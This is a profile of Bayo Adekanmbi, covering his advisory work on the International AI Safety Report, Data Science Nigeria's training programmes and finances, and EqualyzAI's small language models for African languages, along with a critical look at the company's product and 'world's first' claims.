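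In April 2025, with support from the Gates Foundation, DSN took officials from Lagos, Kaduna and Kano to Singapore to see how the country uses AI in public services, while DSN's engineers studied SEA-LION, an LLM for Southeast Asian languages. Like Nigeria, Singapore had faced the problem that models built mainly on English work badly in many of its region's languages. DSN used what it learned in its work on a framework that helps states assess whether they are ready to use AI.

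### The international AI safety report

Adekanmbi's best documented and most international advisory post was as a Senior Adviser to *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The British government commissioned this report on the risks of advanced AI after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, who had earlier contributed to DSN's free e-book. The interim edition of May 2024 lists "Bayo Adekanmbi, Data Science Nigeria" among its 26 Senior Advisers (Bengio, 2024).

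According to the procedures set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appointed senior advisers to give "direction, advice, and support" to the people writing the report. The advisers shared credit as contributors, but the chair had the final decision on the content.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. It notes that Adekanmbi contributed "prior to taking up his role at EqualyzAI", the company he co-founded, so he had taken up that role before the company's public launch in February 2025. The entry for Pascale Fung, who had moved to Meta, has almost the same wording. Perhaps advisers stepped back when they joined AI companies, although the report does not give a reason.

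He does not appear among the Senior Advisers in later editions, including the October 2025 and November updates to *International AI Safety Report 2025* and the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues.

GSMA describes him differently, as the Nigerian government's representative to a "Global AI Safety Network" coordinated by Britain. If GSMA means the safety report, it is probably mistaken. Governments chose their representatives for a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on drafts. Nigeria's nominee for both the interim and first full editions was Olubunmi Ajala of the communications ministry. Ajala was still the nominee in July 2025, according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

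Data Science Nigeria says it brought African perspectives to the report. Both editions have a section on the divide between countries that lead in AI and those that do not, a subject close to his own concerns. But neither edition credits passages to individual advisers, so his influence on the text is unknown.

### The national strategy and other posts

Data Science Nigeria (DSN) contributed to Nigeria's first National AI Strategy. DSN says it worked with the communications ministry, Lagos Business School and others, then helped set up the National AI Collective to put the strategy into practice. The collective's tasks include finding uses for AI in different industries, training executives and supporting start-ups. According to DSN's biography of him, Adekanmbi is also a member of the country's National Artificial Intelligence Policy Expert Group.

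His staff did some of the policy work. Oluwaseun Nifemi, a technical lead at DSN, represented it at a two-day workshop in Abuja on Nigeria's readiness for AI. Participants discussed the draft strategy and asked for a clear plan to carry it out, more attention to ethics, and a group of experts from several fields to oversee it.

The biography lists several other advisory posts, without dates:

- GSMA's AI for Development in Africa Advisory Group
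- Meta's GenAI Community Panel
- the Lagos State Innovation and Research Council
- the African Digital Epidemiology Innovation Network
- the Data for Finance Advisory Board of Insight2Impact, in South Africa

DSN is the only source for these memberships. GSMA's profile of him does not mention its advisory group. DSN had working contacts with some of these bodies, which makes the posts plausible but does not confirm them. For example, it attended a Meta roundtable with Nick Clegg and a workshop on a draft innovation law for Lagos.

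According to the same biography, he also reviewed a UNESCO publication on AI and was one of 12 judges for a $10 million challenge on inclusive growth funded by the Rockefeller and Mastercard foundations. The UNESCO claim is easier to check because the biography gives the page number where his name appears. Data Science Nigeria is also the source for his being named AI Person of the Year at the 2024 Tech Innovation and Telecoms Awards.

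### Regulation, consent and pay

Adekanmbi spoke about regulation on a panel at Art of Technology Lagos, an annual event for officials and technology companies. The panel discussed whether access to data should come first in AI even when it raises ethical concerns. He said that "Innovation and regulation must go hand in hand at all times." He compared AI to vaccines, saying that governments try to reduce the risk of side effects instead of withdrawing the vaccines. He also called data the lifeblood of AI and argued that strong rules could limit its misuse without stopping progress.

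Comparing AI to vaccines supports stricter rules than it may first suggest. Regulators normally require trials before they approve a vaccine, and they keep watching for harm afterwards. Under the same rules, an AI system would need testing before release, which most software does not get. The comparison is weaker on consent. A patient can usually refuse a vaccine, but someone whose phone records help to train a model may never find out. Campaigners raised this problem in 2020, when they asked MTN to tell its customers what it was sharing with state governors.

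DSN contributed to the Hamburg Declaration, an international statement on responsible AI and development. DSN says it used its contribution to call for native speakers and language experts to help build LLMs, because models trained mostly on English absorb cultural biases. It also wanted the people who supply language data to give informed consent and receive fair pay.

If a woman records an hour of Yoruba speech to train an LLM and later changes her mind, the developer can delete the recording, but a model already trained on it will keep some of its influence. The developer may have to retrain the model to remove that influence fully. So before she consents to being recorded, she needs to know who will use her voice and whether they may sell the result.

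Fair pay is harder to define. A single payment is simple and immediate, but a contributor gets nothing more if a company later earns millions from the data. A share of the income would be fairer in that case, but someone would have to track thousands of contributors for years, and many datasets never earn anything. A community fund would be cheaper to run but might leave out the people who did the recording. DSN does not say which kind of payment it prefers in the summary of its contribution.

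## EqualyzAI and ten years of Data Science Nigeria, 2025 to 2026

EqualyzAI launched publicly on 21 February 2025, International Mother Language Day, at DSN's hub in Yaba. Adekanmbi, its chief executive, founded it with Ife Adebara, its chief technology officer, a computational linguist with a doctorate from the University of British Columbia. According to *EqualyzAI Launches as a Groundbreaking AI Language Startup in Africa* (Oluka, 2025), she had already won an award from IRCAI for AfroLID, SERENGETI and Cheetah, AI models that cover 517 African languages.

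Fintech Magazine Africa's *EqualyzAI Unveils AI Solutions to Break Language Barriers* (2025) dates the company's founding to January 2023. Adekanmbi seems to have taken up his post there later, because the *International AI Safety Report* places his role at EqualyzAI after his advisory work, which began no earlier than the end of 2023.

His case for the company was partly cultural. He told BusinessDay that several Nigerian languages had died out because nobody had digitised them, and that a lack of African languages online would lead to "a form of neo-colonialism". But languages usually die because parents stop speaking them to their children. Recordings alone cannot reverse that, though they give later learners something to work from.

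EqualyzAI's plans also leave out the languages most at risk of dying out. According to Fintech Magazine Africa, it aims to cover more than 75 languages with at least a million speakers each, and its first language model was for Yoruba and Hausa, which are in no danger. However, ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists Adekanmbi as a co-author of a 2024 paper on translating Tangale, a smaller language from north-eastern Nigeria.

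### Why AI works less well in African languages

Most African languages are low-resource, meaning that little digital text or speech exists in them for training AI. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but they account for less than 1% of web content, according to GSMA's *Beyond the Digital Divide*. LLMs therefore have far less training data in these languages than in English.

Tokens add to the problem because developers usually choose them by how often strings of letters occur in the training text. A common English word gets its own token, while a Yoruba word is split into several. Suppose an English sentence takes 10 tokens and its Yoruba translation takes 25. The model then has 25 chances to go wrong instead of 10, and a customer who pays by the token pays two and a half times as much.

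Tone also changes the meaning of Yoruba words. *Ọkọ* means husband, *ọkọ̀* means vehicle and *ọkọ́* means hoe, but many people leave out the tone marks when they type. A fluent reader can tell from context which word the writer meant, but a model needs many examples to learn to do the same.

The kind of training text matters as well as the amount. In an April 2025 press release, which Information Today carried as *EqualyzAI Launches Groundbreaking Technology to Bridge Global AI Divide* (2025), the company argued that many African models rely on scraped web pages, religious texts and radio broadcasts, which miss everyday conversation. A model that learned Hausa largely from scripture may respond badly to a complaint about a failed bank transfer. Nigerians also often mix English and a local language in one sentence, which is rare in such texts.

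### Why the company chose small models

A small language model has far fewer parameters than the largest LLMs. In the Llama 3.2 family, from the American company Meta, the largest model has 90 billion parameters and the smallest has 1 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the large model needs about 180 gigabytes of memory and the small one about 2, which a good phone can hold. A small model is therefore cheaper to run and can sometimes work offline. In its white paper on small models, EqualyzAI gave unreliable internet connections and scarce computing power as reasons to use them in Africa.

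A small model stores less general knowledge, though, and tends to be worse at complicated requests. That may not matter much if it is used only to explain savings accounts in Hausa. The company still had to collect its own data, because making a model smaller does not produce more Hausa text.

### DataCollect, uLearn and AfroSLM

It does this with an app called DataCollect. EqualyzAI rewards native speakers for recording their dialect, checking translations, translating sentences that mix languages and labelling pictures. The April 2025 press release describes a product called Equalyz Crowd in almost the same words, so the company probably renamed the app.

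When people at the launch asked how EqualyzAI would keep the data accurate and free from discrimination, Adekanmbi said that expert linguists review it in two stages, according to TechCabal's *International mother language day* (2025). Linguists can catch a bad translation, but they are less likely to notice that some groups of speakers are missing. If nine out of ten Hausa recordings came from men in Kano, all of them could be correct and the resulting model might still make errors when a woman from Sokoto speaks. To rule this out, the company would have to check speakers' sex, age and region as well as what they said.

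uLearn is for teachers. It produces lesson plans, notes and quizzes in English and local languages, and pupils and parents can use it to make material for elementary science. According to IRCAI's *uLearn* (2025), it works much like LLMiner, but draws on trusted textbooks and selected websites. This should keep lessons close to the curriculum. A translation error can still creep in after the software has found the right page, and a teacher who does not know the Yoruba term for "evaporation" may not spot it.

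AfroSLM 1.0 is a small language model for teaching people about money in Yoruba and Hausa. Rashidat Sikiru, a machine learning engineer, demonstrated it at the launch by comparing its translation of a financial conversation with Google Translate's. TechCabal reported that AfroSLM kept the context that Google Translate lost.

The Hausa for interest on a loan is *kudin ruwa*, literally "water money", which a general translator could plausibly mistake for a water bill. But companies naturally choose demonstration examples that their products get right. Adebara went further in the April press release, saying that the company's small models "consistently outperform much larger global models" in African languages. To support this, EqualyzAI would need to publish a few hundred financial sentences that AfroSLM had not seen in training, and have bilingual speakers rate the translations without knowing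 which system produced them.

The company also demonstrated Honey, a WhatsApp chatbot about pregnancy and reproductive health, and later announced AgentZero, a customer service chatbot that recognises slang. It calls some of its products "agentic", a term for AI that can carry out several steps towards a goal with little supervision, though writing a quiz on request is a fairly modest example.

### The claim to be first

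In the April 2025 press release, EqualyzAI claimed to have developed "the world's first AI models built from the ground up" around African languages and cultures. ITWeb Africa's *Nigerian start-up equalyz AI aims to bridge the AI divide* quoted the company's claim.

The claim is wrong as it stands. Adebara and colleagues published SERENGETI in 2023, two years before the press release. In 2024 the South African company Lelapa AI released InkubaLM, a model it trained from scratch on languages including Yoruba and Hausa. The company's paper *InkubaLM* presents it as a compact model for African communities without extensive computing resources.

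uLearn, the product that the company offered as an example, does not fit the claim either. In the next sentence of the press release, EqualyzAI described it as a use of Llama 2, a general-purpose model from Meta. By the time of its IRCAI entry, uLearn was using Llama 3. Building on Llama was a sensible choice, since training a comparable model from nothing costs a great deal, but it is the opposite of building from the ground up.

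AfroSLM is harder to judge because the launch coverage does not mention whether EqualyzAI trained it from scratch or adapted an existing model. A narrower claim, such as that it is the first small model for financial education in Yoruba and Hausa, might be true.

### Research on Pidgin and Yoruba

Adekanmbi and Adebara were more cautious in their research. In April 2025 they and two colleagues presented a paper at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on the difficulties of applying deep learning, held at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

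Oladipupo, Soronnadi and colleagues (2025), in *How Effective Are AI Models in Translating English Scientific Texts*, tested how well AI translates biology from English into Nigerian Pidgin. They built a new dataset of biological texts and compared five models, including GPT-4 and AfriTeVa, which other researchers had trained from scratch on ten African languages in 2022. They used four measures:

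- BLEU counts how many of the translation's words, and runs of up to four words, also appear in a human translation.
- chrF makes a similar comparison with short runs of letters.
- TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the human translation, so a lower score is better.
- AfriCOMET is itself an AI model, which predicts how a person would rate the translation.

One measure is not enough to judge a translation into Pidgin. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (2024) gives both "Dem born am for Jos, Nigeria" and "Dem bon am for Jos for inside Naija" as versions of "He was born in Jos, Nigeria". Suppose a model writes the first and the human translator wrote the second. Four of the model's six words match, but no run of four words does, so the basic BLEU score for that sentence is zero. chrF, which compares characters, gives a higher score because "born" and "bon" share most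 of their letters. A low BLEU score may therefore reflect a different variety or spelling of Pidgin rather than a mistake.

Oladipupo and colleagues found "significant gaps in model performance", though their abstract gives no scores or sample size. They recommended more training on scientific text, better datasets and closer work with native speakers. The paper won the workshop's Didactic Paper Award, according to Data Science Nigeria's 2024/25 annual report, *Localising AI Possibilities for Sustainable Socioeconomic Impact* (2025). AfroSLM was not among the five models, so the paper is not evidence for or against the company's claims about it.

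A related study of Yoruba looked at advice on animal health. DSN reports that extra training on the subject improved the translations, but the models still struggled with specialist vocabulary and the structure of Yoruba words. This supports EqualyzAI's decision to collect data for particular subjects, and suggests that a model trained to discuss savings would need a lot more work before it could advise farmers about sick animals.

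### Turning to speech

By April 2026, EqualyzAI described itself as a builder of "voice-first" AI that works on any device, with or without the internet, according to the Global Inclusive Growth Summit's profile of Adekanmbi. Speech suits people who cannot read and people who speak a language fluently but seldom write it.

Voice is technically harder than text because errors add up from one step to the next. If speech recognition gets 90% of requests right and the language model answers 90% of those correctly, only 81% of callers get a correct answer, and problems with the spoken reply can lower that further.

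People can use AI models without the internet in two ways. A smartphone can store all the models, which takes up memory and drains the battery. Someone with a basic phone could call a model on a distant server, but they would need a phone signal, and somebody would have to pay for the call. The profile does not specify which method EqualyzAI uses.

The company has strong competition. The Nigerian start-up Intron expanded its voice model, Sahara, to 57 languages, 23 of them African, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa’s languages are becoming the next AI battleground*. Free data is also becoming easier to find. Siyavora and Diack (2026) announced in *WAXAL* that Google had released speech data for 27 African languages under a permissive licence. EqualyzAI's recordings will be worth most where they include dialects, slang or subjects that the free collections lack.

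News coverage up to December 2026 does not seem to include a funding round for EqualyzAI, a count of its users or a published test of AfroSLM. In uLearn's 2025 entry, IRCAI listed the project's needs as funding, customers, publicity and computing power.

### Where the non-profit ends and the company begins

uLearn appears under both organisations' names. EqualyzAI launched it as a product and is the organisation in the IRCAI entry, while DSN describes it as a "DSN Solution" in its annual report. LLMiner, which DSN developed for Lagos State, also appears among EqualyzAI's products. The Honey chatbot closely resembles the family planning chatbot that DSN tested in Lagos, though no source identifies them as the same product.

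The two also share people. Adekanmbi runs both, and DSN's staff list for 2024/25 includes Adebara and all four employees whom TechCabal named as presenters at EqualyzAI's launch. In its report, DSN describes an award to EqualyzAI as recognition of "our pioneering work".

The relationship between DSN and EqualyzAI has confused outsiders. In October 2024 Techeconomy, a Nigerian business news site, described DSN as "now known as equalyzAI". A year later, its *Data Science Nigeria Concludes 8th AI Bootcamp* (2025) called EqualyzAI "a DSN-incubated startup", which fits the evidence better, since DSN has kept its own name, accounts and projects. According to an article on African speech data carried by NTU (2025), a Singaporean university, DSN was collecting recordings in Bambara, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. The article mentioned EqualyzAI as a separate organisation.

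Start-ups often begin inside another organisation and save money by sharing its staff and rooms. DSN, however, is a non-profit that depends on grants, whereas a company can pay its profits to its owners. If donors helped to pay for uLearn, they would want to know whether EqualyzAI pays DSN for using it. None of the accounts of uLearn identifies its owner. EqualyzAI is not on DSN's list of clients and donors for 2024/25, although a small payment could be part of the $29,000 that DSN lists as training and other income. In 2022 Adekanmbi said that profits from DSN AI Innovation Limited would help to fund DSN's free classes, but no source connects that company with EqualyzAI.

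### One million AI talents

Adekanmbi set DSN a goal of one million AI talents in ten years, a period that ends in December 2026. DSN's 2024/25 report gives a total of more than 850,000 online and offline learners. DSN's founder page credits him with training over 500,000 people, but he was already using that number in 2022, so it is probably out of date.

By DSN's own broad measure, its number of learners grew from 500,000 to 850,000 in about three years, or by roughly 117,000 a year. At that rate, DSN was on course to pass one million in late 2026, very close to its deadline.

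Far fewer people had reached an advanced level. DSN's figures for its recent programmes show how quickly the numbers fall:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| All online and offline learners | Over 850,000 |
| Learners in Microsoft-supported classes | Over 40,000 |
| Participants from whom DSN chose the 2024 bootcamp | Over 30,000 |
| Places at the 2024 bootcamp | 200 |

The bootcamp accepted fewer than one in 150 of those participants. The next year, according to Techeconomy, more than 32,000 people applied for 150 places, or about one place for every 213 applicants. Many of those who missed out may have been good data scientists, since the number of beds limits the bootcamp as much as the number of skilled applicants does. Even eight bootcamps of 200 people would have trained only 1,600, about 0.2% of all DSN's learners.

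Most of the others cannot have had much in-person teaching. DSN reports 8,500 hours of free face-to-face classes, which would average one hour for each of the 850,000 learners if 100 people had attended every hour. Some will have learned a great deal online.

Cheap mass training makes such totals easier to reach. In February 2025 Microsoft pledged $1 million to train one million Nigerians in AI by 2026, with DSN as a major partner. That is one dollar per person, which can pay for access to an online course but hardly for individual tutoring.

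DSN also made 40 beginners' videos in Yoruba and a similar series in Hausa. In his introduction to the annual report, Adekanmbi describes this material as "reaching more than 100 million people in West Africa". That is roughly how many people speak the two languages, whereas DSN's YouTube videos had 992,080 views in total.

Women made up 30% of attendees at the 2024 bootcamp. That was above the 5% Adekanmbi had reported for DSN's Kaggle contests in 2019, but below the 40% minimum DSN had set at the time for its competitive programmes.

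### DSN's money

DSN's income in 2024/25 was about $3.43 million and its spending about $2.30 million. Grants and project finance made up 99% of its income. In 2019 Adekanmbi wanted DSN to depend less on grants and sponsors, but judging by these figures, it had made little progress.

About 85% of income came from two donors, who gave $1.5 million and $1.39 million. Judging by the order of the donor table, the first was Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the second was the Gates Foundation. Google.org was also supporting a DSN programme to prepare 20,000 Nigerians for technical careers, so losing a single donor could affect thousands of students.

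Contractors and consultants were the largest expense, at about $1.28 million, or 56% of spending. The accounts do not show how much of this went to teaching and how much to systems for state governments. DSN took in about $1.13 million more than it spent that year. Some or all of that may be grant money for projects still under way.
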